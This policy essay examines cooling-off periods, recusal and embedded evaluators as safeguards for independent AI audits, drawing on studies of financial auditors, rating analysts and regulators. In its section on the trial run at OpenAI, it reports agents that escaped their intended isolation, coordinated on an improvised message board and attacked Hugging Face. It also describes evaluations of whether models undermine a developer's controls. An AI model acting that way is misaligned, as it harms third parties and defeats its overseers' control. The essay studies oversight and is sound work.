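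An evaluator could instead ask the developer to promise, in the contract for the assessment, not to hire members of the team for a year. This is also risky, because in 2007 a California appeal court refused to enforce a consulting firm's contract that barred its client from hiring any of its staff for 12 months. The client had hired someone who never worked on its project, and the court left open whether a narrower clause might survive. A narrower clause is less likely to survive under the 2024 law, which says that section 16600 also protects people who are not parties to the contract.

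Several useful measures remain lawful because they don't stop anyone from taking a job. Entry rules are unaffected, since an employer can decide which staff work on which audit. It can also forbid staff from discussing jobs with a developer they are auditing, remove them from the audit if they do, and hold former staff to confidentiality. It can promise its readers that if a developer hires a member of the audit team within a year, it will disclose the hire publicly and have someone else recheck that person's work. A longer paid notice period would help only a little, because Californian employees can generally resign when they like.

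In California, only a legislature can reliably create a cooling-off period that starts when someone leaves a post. The statute would need to repeat the 2025 bill's "notwithstanding" clause and should name the individuals the rule covers.

### Three people under the same rules

The same person can get quite different results under these rules. AB 1405 is the only rule in the table that a legislature wrote for AI auditors. The entries for financial auditors show what would happen if AI law copied the rules for that profession.

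| Rule | Safety researcher who left the auditee eight months ago | Engineer from a rival developer | Evaluator offered a job by the auditee mid-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, April 2025 text | Must wait four more months, whatever her old role | May start now | May discuss the job, but must wait until 12 months after the audit to take it |
| AB 1405, as signed | Must wait four more months if her old role materially involved the subject of the audit | May start now, unless some other tie would impair her independence | Must decline to discuss it or leave the audit; may take it afterwards |
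| US rules for financial auditors | Barred if the audit covers any time she worked there | May start now | Must report the offer and step off; her firm may lose the client if she takes a top finance post |
| EU rules for financial auditors | Barred if the audit covers any time she worked there and the job could look like a conflict | May start now | If she leads the audit, must wait one or two years for a management or board post |
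| Brundage and colleagues | May answer a narrow technical question under another lead auditor, with disclosure | Unclear | Must wait, for a period they don't specify |

Suppose the safety researcher built software that watches the developer's AI agents for bad behaviour. If the audit is about protections against biological weapons, the signed Act probably lets her start today. If it is about monitoring, she has to wait four months, and even then it is unclear whether she may evaluate her own software. The Act separately forbids an auditor to evaluate its own work, with no time limit, but "the auditor" may mean her firm, which didn't build the software. A careful firm would not let her evaluate the software for as long as the developer uses it.

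The answer might be different if she joined a licensed accounting firm. The accountants' code would then replace the 12-month rule, and its restriction depends on the period under audit. She could start immediately on an audit covering only the past six months, but not on one covering the past year. It is odd for the answer to depend on who employs her.

Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, she could help immediately, for instance by showing the team where the monitoring records are and what usually goes wrong with them. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the work. This would be less likely if she were limited to explaining the system, as a former employee who still holds shares would be.

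The engineer from the rival is a much easier case on entry. She knows how people build frontier models and did no work at the audited company that she might want to defend. Brundage and colleagues leave it unclear whether she would have to wait. Their summary calls for waits between "industry and audit roles", which would include her, but their fuller discussion mentions only moves between auditors and the companies they audit. The narrower version is better because overseers need people like her, and a wait would keep them from using her knowledge while it is current.

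The risks are that she still has a stake in her old company, or that she goes back to it. The rules on shares apply to the first risk. The second is more serious, because after six months inside the auditee's systems she would know things that would be valuable to her old employer. The auditee could reasonably ask the evaluator to keep her away from its most valuable training methods unless the audit depends on them. It should not be able to veto her altogether, because it could then use the same argument against almost anyone who understands the technology.

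The evaluator has done nothing wrong by receiving the job offer. AB 1405 forbids her to seek, solicit, negotiate or accept such a job, but it doesn't forbid her to receive an unexpected email about one. Once she replies to ask about the salary, she has probably broken the Act. If she is interested, she should tell her employer the same day and leave the audit, and a colleague should recheck whatever she has already written. When METR's evaluator had job talks with Anthropic, METR only had to disclose them so that readers could take them into account. A registered auditor conducting a covered audit, however, would have to stop such talks or replace the evaluator.

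The developer may benefit when an auditor leaves to work for it. If she is the team's best investigator and has just found something embarrassing, an attractive job offer could remove her from the audit, even if nobody at the company intended that. AB 1405 places no duty on the developer here, but under the Justice Department's rule the company must promise not to hire its monitor for three years, so it cannot make such an offer.

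## What cooling-off periods prevent and what they cost

Exit rules are based on the assumption that an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer will go easy on it, which economists call capture. Economists also have a rival prediction, that the hope of a job makes overseers more rigorous. A developer hiring a safety researcher has little use for someone who overlooked an obvious flaw, so an evaluator could impress it by finding a subtle one. If so, a waiting period weakens a reason to do good work, besides reducing the number of people in the field.

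Both predictions could be true of the same evaluator. She might privately tell the developer about every flaw to show her skill, then understate the worst ones in the published report. The best evidence on which effect is stronger comes from older professions.

### Auditors who join their clients

*Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that, in 1998 and 1999, companies that employed a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals than other companies. Accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash received, and unusually large accruals can mean that managers are manipulating the figures. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were significantly more likely to get a clean audit opinion if their executives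 had once worked for the audit firm.

Other studies found no harm when companies hired from their auditors. HKUST (2011) describes research by Geiger, Lennox and North on 3,176 accounting and finance officers whom companies hired between 1985 and July 2002. Only 193 of them, about 6%, came from their new employer's auditor, and the quality of financial reporting did not suffer. Daugherty and Dickins (2008), in *The Value of 'Cooling Off'*, cite an earlier study by Geiger and two different co-authors that also found no significant difference in how much companies managed their earnings.

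The results may differ partly because Menon and Williams studied former partners, who probably have more influence over their old firm than the less senior staff in Geiger's earlier study. Daugherty and Dickins also point to research in which the effect depended on the person's old rank and how long ago they had left the audit firm. A clean opinion is also ambiguous evidence, because a company that hires its auditor's staff may simply keep better accounts.

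This evidence is only loosely relevant to AI. The studies mostly examine companies after an auditor joins them, whereas the main worry about an evaluator is what she wrote before she left. Other professions offer a better test of that.

### Leniency towards a future employer

Credit-rating analysts judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings and found that the analysts inflated ratings for their future employers before changing jobs. They found no evidence that the analysts inflated ratings for the other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, describe the effect as modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings.

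Tabakovic and Wollmann studied the US patent office, where many examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications. They linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The average grant rate was 63%.

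Several findings count against the explanation that examiners simply joined firms whose applications they had good reason to approve. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty. Examiners were more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, presumably because they wanted to work in that area and did not yet know who would hire them. They were most lenient in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents they granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

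### Rigour as a job application

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found strong evidence for the rival prediction. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and their 24,406 ratings of securities issued from 2000 to 2009, which banks had assembled from loans and other debts. She measured accuracy using later corrections by a separate team at Moody's. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than peers rating similar products was 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank.

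Banks may simply have hired the best analysts, who would have been accurate anyway, so Kempf looked at changes in an individual analyst's prospects, for example when banks suddenly began hiring more people. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%. She also found some favouritism. Optimism about one bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire the analyst, though it did not improve the analyst's overall job prospects.

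deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Moving from a typical firm to one at the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% greater likelihood of charging the company's chief executive.

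The study also contains some contrary results. Lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker outcomes on some measures if they worked in Washington or if the new firm employed many former SEC staff. More importantly, the study covered only cases in which the SEC had filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have persuaded colleagues to drop a case before charges were filed. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, thought the study's limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions.

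*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators. It reported that more regulators left for private jobs around periods of strict enforcement. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect fewer to leave at such times. The researchers suggest that banks were paying for knowledge of complicated rules, which could instead tempt regulators to favor complexity. They caution that the result is not conclusive. It covers whole agencies, so a few regulators could have done favors for particular banks without affecting the trend.

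### How both can be right

Most evidence of leniency comes from comparing how an overseer treated a future employer with how they treated other firms, while most evidence of rigour comes from comparing their overall record with their colleagues'. An overseer can be unusually good at the job and still favour one firm, and Kempf found signs of both at Moody's.

What the employer wants also matters. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs someone who knows how to build a strong case, while a patent firm earns its fees by getting applications approved. A developer wants excellent researchers, so it should reward rigour, but it also benefits from a reassuring public report. Developers can judge an evaluator's technical skill much better than the public can, so she may gain more from doing thorough work in private than from publishing blunt findings.

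I also expect favouritism towards a future employer to matter more in frontier AI than in credit ratings, because there are so few developers that an evaluator who moves to one may well have assessed it. In Kempf's sample, 27% of analysts later joined a prestigious bank that did business with Moody's, but only 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated. The greater risk in AI supports a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company she assessed. The evidence that job prospects encourage rigour is a reason to let her join other developers without waiting. Kempf expects a broad ban to reduce analysts' effort more than one limited to firms they have recently rated.

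### Evidence on the waiting period itself

These studies are about job moves, and few researchers have measured the effects of a waiting period. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their results alone do not justify one, because it could deter talented people from becoming examiners and might reduce the effort of those who do.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) comes closest to a direct test of the effects of cooling-off periods. US law bars senior federal staff from contacting their former agency on a new employer's behalf for one year, though they may take the job and give advice behind the scenes. The restriction applies only above a basic salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021), so the researchers could look for people who kept their pay just below it.

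The researchers found salaries clustered just below the threshold in 33 agencies. About half the staff in those agencies kept their pay low enough to avoid the rule, giving up an average of $6,400. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster only after that. Once the rule applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the prospect of outside work had been making them lenient.

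This seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues, who studied lawyers at the same agency, but the two studies made different comparisons. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at what changed when the rule took effect, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left the agency with those who stayed, and only in cases that had led to charges. The Kalmenovitz study is the better guide to the effects of a restriction, though it covers only a ban on contact, which is milder than a ban on taking the job.

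The researchers also modeled the effects of other rules across the federal government. Abolishing the one-year restriction would increase leniency by 1.7% and the supply of staff by 0.2%. Extending it to two years would reduce leniency by another 0.5% and the supply of staff by another 0.13%. In the model, the second year reduces leniency by less than a third as much as the first, but reduces the supply of staff by about two-thirds as much. The effects are small partly because staff can avoid the rule by staying below the salary threshold.

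That kind of avoidance could be a problem for AI too. If an exit rule covered only lead auditors, fewer people would have to wait, but some of the best evaluators might refuse to lead audits. In the federal study, the staff who held down their pay had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues until they neared the threshold. A rule that covered everyone who helped write the conclusions would be harder to avoid, but it would make more people wait.

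Results for other groups are mixed. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite studies that found such restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners and state legislators, but a significant effect on congressional staff. *Does the Length of the Cooling-Off Period Affect Audit Quality?* (Mattocks, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines a different kind of wait, the time Australian audit partners had to spend away from a client before returning. Longer absences were associated with somewhat better audits after the partner returned, but worse audits while the partner was away.

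### Loyalty to a past employer

The evidence for an entry rule is stronger. It comes from a study of the SEC accountants who review companies' financial statements, many of whom used to work for one of the four largest audit firms. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) examines the careers of more than 250 of these accountants and over 19,000 reviews. Among statements that later turned out to contain an error, review teams were about 30% less likely to catch it if a member had previously worked for the company's auditor.

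The gap looks larger in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, the McCombs School of Business's summary of the published version. Teams with a tied reviewer flagged errors 16% to 19% of the time, depending on team size, compared with 32% for teams without one. Tied reviewers asked fewer questions and pushed back less on the answers. Toynbee, in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, stresses that this happened even though the reviewers had no financial stake in the result.

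By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, but the comparison covered only 195 lawyer-case pairings. The lawyers were also pursuing companies that already faced charges, whereas the accountants had to notice that something was wrong, which is closer to an AI evaluator's job. People can easily overlook a problem without meaning to, and Toynbee suspects that the accountants' bias was unconscious.

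If that comparison holds, California's 12-month entry rule is too short to remove the bias. The effect among the SEC's accountants was strongest in their first three to five years there. Their chance of being assigned to review a client of their old firm was 3% in the first year and 25% in the second, so the SEC seems to have avoided such assignments only in the first year. Working elsewhere between the audit firm and the SEC reduced the effect, so a wait probably does some good.

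A cooling-off period may not help when overseers miss problems because of how they were trained. An auditor who trained at one firm may see its habits as normal and fail to question them in a client's accounts. Similarly, a researcher who learned to test models at a developer might not notice a weakness in its methods years later. Working with a colleague who trained elsewhere would help her more than another six months away.

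### How many people would be waiting

The burden of an entry rule depends on how many people arrive from developers and how long they have to wait. Once a rule has been in force for a while, the number of people waiting at any time is the number who arrive each year multiplied by the wait in years.

If 40 people a year left frontier developers to become overseers, a one-year wait before they could oversee any developer would keep 40 people out of the work at any time, nearly as many as METR's full-time staff. A two-year wait would keep out 80. If each person were barred only from auditing a former employer, and the arrivals came equally from five developers, a one-year wait would keep just eight of the 40 off any one audit.

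The burden of cooling-off periods looks different as a share of the experienced workforce. If people from developers stay in oversight for an average of four years, including any cooling-off period, there will be 160 of them at any time.

| Entry rule | People barred from any one audit | People available for it |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | 160 |
| One year, former employer only | 8 | 152 |
| Two years, former employer only | 16 | 144 |
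| One year, all developers | 40 | 120 |
| Two years, all developers | 80 | 80 |

A two-year wait covering every developer would therefore sideline half the people who know the most about how developers work. A two-year wait covering only their former employer would sideline a tenth of them, and the evidence on loyalty suggests that even the second year would have some benefit.

These averages can understate the effect on a large developer. If half the arrivals came from one such company, a one-year rule would bar 20 people from auditing it and an average of five from auditing each of the others. Auditors would therefore lose the most inside knowledge about the company with the most former staff in the field.

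The number of people waiting can also understate how much a rule reduces the number available. Suppose a one-year wait for all developers deterred a quarter of the people who would otherwise have come. Only 30 people would be waiting instead of 40, but the number available would fall to 90 because ten people a year would never arrive.

An exit rule applies to people who are already leaving oversight, but it may discourage others from joining. *Independence at What Cost?* (Pandey, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines about 130,000 job changes at the eight largest US accounting firms from 1997 to 2012. After the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002, accountants became 3 percentage points less likely than comparable consultants to join their firm's audit clients, a fall of 62.5% relative to the average. The share of students with high entrance-exam scores who intended to study accounting fell by about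 a quarter.

The one-year wait can't explain all of that. The same law stopped audit firms from selling most consulting services to audit clients, which narrowed accountants' experience and made them less attractive to employers. Accountants also became less likely to join clients of other audit firms, where no waiting period applied. Still, the study suggests that independence rules can make a profession less appealing to people with good alternatives.

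AI researchers have unusually good alternatives to oversight work. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A graduate deciding between METR and Anthropic may care a lot about whether a few years at METR would make it harder to join Anthropic later.

### Moves in 2025 and 2026

The figure of 40 arrivals is only an illustration. Public reports identify few real moves by named people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in late 2024 and launched AVERI about 15 months later, so he would have satisfied a one-year entry rule. METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic.

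These three cases, one move in each direction and one negotiation, are far too few to estimate a rate. The sample is also biased, because journalists notice when a director changes jobs but not when a junior engineer does. Founders and directors may also behave differently from the evaluators who run the tests.

A proper count would be fairly easy. Lucca and his colleagues reconstructed 35,000 careers from online CVs, and the main AI evaluators and government institutes probably employ hundreds of people in total. The most useful figures would be how many people each organisation hired from each developer in a year, how many it lost to each, and how many of those who left had assessed their new employer in the previous 12 months. Legislators could put these real numbers into the table above before choosing how long the wait should be. Regulators could also require overseers to report the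 figures every year, to see whether a rule was driving people away.

### Alternatives to a longer wait

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions on former officials should vary with the agency they left and the job they are taking. AI rules could do the same. An overseer who leaves to handle a developer's dealings with auditors is a bigger concern than one who leaves to work on a coding tool. A one-year ban on contacting her former colleagues, like the federal one, would address part of that problem without keeping her out of work. It would do less to stop her from softening a report to get the job while she is still an overseer.

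Narrower recusal keeps a person away from particular subjects instead of a whole company. It imposes little burden and is the obvious way to stop people from reviewing their own work. But the SEC's accountants were biased even though they were reviewing their old firm's clients, not the firm itself. A rule that covered only the safeguards a researcher had personally built would miss that kind of loyalty. Recusal therefore works better alongside a short wait than in place of one.

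Disclosure is less burdensome still. Daugherty and Dickins prefer it to a uniform one-year wait, arguing that investors can judge each appointment and sell their shares if they dislike it. According to ProMarket, the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires firms to name credit-rating analysts who leave to work for companies they covered. Readers of an AI audit have less information than investors and often no practical way to respond. Disclosure would mainly help a regulator decide whose work to recheck.

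Mixed teams are a popular compromise, but in the SEC study, teams with even one tied reviewer missed more errors. The other reviewers evidently did not make up the difference, and they may have deferred to the person who seemed to know the audit firm best. An AI team with a former employee of the developer would run the same risk, because she is there for her knowledge of the systems. Like a former employee who still holds shares, she should advise but not decide. Loyalty fades slowly, so that limit should probably last about three years, well beyond any waiting period.

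**A second reviewer** looks more promising. Koivula and Tlaie recommend the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people must check important work, along with moving assessors to a different company after a set time. The SEC figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If a tied team catches 16% to 19% of errors and an untied team catches 32%, the two together would catch 43% to 45%, assuming their results are independent. That is probably optimistic, because some errors are hard for everybody to find. But even if the untied team caught every error the tied team did, the total would still be 32%, the same as for an untied team alone.

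The second reviewer has to scrutinize the work rather than simply approve it. At the patent office, a supervisor must review all of an examiner's applications, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp. Supervisors are busy with their own cases and benefit when their unit produces more decisions. At Moody's, a separate team revised the ratings, and the original analyst had no direct influence over the revisions. An AI overseer should follow Moody's example and use a reviewer who has time set aside, can see the underlying evidence and doesn't report to the lead auditor. The repeat checks in Gujarat worked on a similar principle.

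A second review, however, takes up scarce experts' time. If it took a quarter as long as the original audit, a field with enough people for 20 audits a year could do only 16. A one-year wait that applies only to auditing a former employer reduces capacity much less. Requiring both the wait and a second review therefore makes sense only where a mistake would be most serious, or where somebody on the team has a recent tie to the company being audited.

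De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023) finds that, in its model, letting a regulator's report determine whether she may join the firm is usually more efficient than banning all such moves. For AI, that could mean making an evaluator wait after a favourable report but not after a critical one. This would remove the reward for leniency while keeping the reward for finding problems. But most evaluations of frontier models contain both good and bad news, so somebody would have to decide whether each report counted as favourable or critical. Evaluators might also exaggerate minor faults to avoid the wait.

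Paying people during the cooling-off period would make any of these rules fairer to them. Paying 40 people $300,000 a year each would cost $12 million a year. A pooled fund could cover that, but it would not replace the expertise lost while they wait. People waiting to enter oversight could at least use the time to train others or design tests that several evaluators could use.

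## Evaluators who work inside a developer

Unlike cooling-off periods, embedding brings overseers closer to the companies they check. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, often for months, with continuing access to its staff and systems, but remains an employee of an outside organisation. Ordinary outside tests start with a finished model, so they may show that it behaves badly without showing why. An embedded evaluator can follow the model's development and investigate the decisions behind its behaviour, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains.

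Six METR employees have worked this way at Anthropic since October 2026. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The six cannot see customer data or privileged conversations with lawyers. They also cannot normally see the models' architecture, because they might later work at a rival. Anthropic says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify that.

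The team answers to METR, but most of METR can't see what it is doing, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves very few colleagues who could notice if the team became too trusting.

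### A trial run at OpenAI

METR had already tried a short embedding in the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

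As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate, so the public got no independent account of these.

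The investigators planned to stay for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, because a single visit on the original terms would have produced a much weaker report.

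In July, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and training was outside the investigation's scope.

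The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents built from one of OpenAI's models. That model had taken part in the misconduct on the message board. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but said they might have missed them. An embedded evaluator who cannot take confidential data off the premises may often have to use the developer's models, so it would be sensible for a person or another company's model to recheck a sample of the analysis.

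OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators could still describe the terms of their work and state whether redactions had removed anything important. They reported that none had, apart from the cases noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

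Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Their unusually candid admission is evidence that the need for future access can influence a report even without payment.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

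### From a pledge to an accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI and proposed three steps towards it, starting with embedded evaluators. Under his plan, each frontier company would give an outside team permanent, employee-like access. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

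OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Later in September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it had not yet decided what the firm would see or how the firm would report.

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company runs controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

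The accord is broader than the September pledges because it covers Google, Meta and xAI, but it is less demanding. A developer could satisfy it by having an auditor visit for a week each year. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

The most useful addition for embedded evaluators is a board committee of independent directors to whom they can report directly. If evaluators report only to the managers whose work they check, those managers can quietly ignore them. Also reporting to independent directors would make that harder, although the directors owe their duties to the company, not the public.

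### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, two days after the accord, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Press reports named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three acted outside established procedures and broke "the trust essential to our work".

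Korbak and Balesni said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to a CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The BBC understood that the three did not lose their jobs for raising safety concerns, according to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*.

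Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not connect the dismissals to that work. The press reports do not identify the information allegedly leaked or the organisation that received it.

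Both accounts could be accurate, since talking to an evaluator without permission might itself have been the violation. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was fair because they don't know what the researchers passed on or what they had permission to share. Whoever was right, the episode is a problem for embedding evaluators, who learn a great deal from what employees mention unprompted. Employees will mention less if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

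Federal rules forbid nuclear plant operators to punish workers for taking safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). California's 2025 frontier AI law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it does not list private evaluators among the recipients. Until a law protects reports to evaluators, each contract that places them inside a developer should state what staff may tell them, and the developer should promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

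### What the agreements allow

The right to publish was the hardest part of the negotiations. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

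On 15 October Anthropic announced METR's placement and three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is at the third level, which adds employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table gives the best-documented terms.

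| Evaluator and host | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with a few fixed exclusions | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly call them excessive |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | What it needs to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
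| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's controls, that tough tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Its reports will also list the questions it could not assess.

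Under one of its terms, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction is a reasonable safeguard against publishing rumours, but an employee's account of a rushed decision may be the only evidence that it was rushed.

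Mowshowitz approves of OpenAI's four choices but argues on thezvi that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI decides what access to give based on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator with employee-like access could follow up on something unexpected, while one with selected access has to know what to ask for. METR's terms at Anthropic are better in this respect, and they also improve on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, which let OpenAI redact anything not yet public.

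Even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as METR found when Anthropic withheld most of its best evidence about how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. A developer can also remove an evaluator without a veto, by letting their agreement lapse, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to host anyone. Apollo's agreement will end after four months unless OpenAI renews it. Evaluators could protect themselves a little by agreeing beforehand that they may publish their findings, and the reasons for their departure, if a placement ends early.

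### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress make embedding compulsory. His outline for legislation had five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

- risk assessments before a company trains advanced models or uses them internally;
- independent safety tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
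- embedded evaluators with employee-like access;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before its models advance further.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests. This is stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated, which would only have required evaluators to register. Amodei also argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, which is a good reason not to depend on the accord.

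Critics thought the proposal was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk assessments, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he asks who would conduct them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He suspects that a reluctant company could comply with the wording of such a law without serving its purpose, and he sees embedded evaluators as a partial answer. Embedded evaluators would be a better answer if someone other than the company chose them.

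### Familiarity, dependence and advice

Embedding helps evaluators see problems but makes it harder for them to stay detached. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture of deference towards the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. This can happen without anyone offering a bribe or a job. Evaluators who eat lunch with a safety team come to know how hard its members work, and may accept explanations they would question in a stranger's report.

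METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can work closely with a developer and still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, among other faults. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. But METR wrote the review before its staff began working inside Anthropic, so the review does not show how daily contact will affect METR's willingness to criticise.

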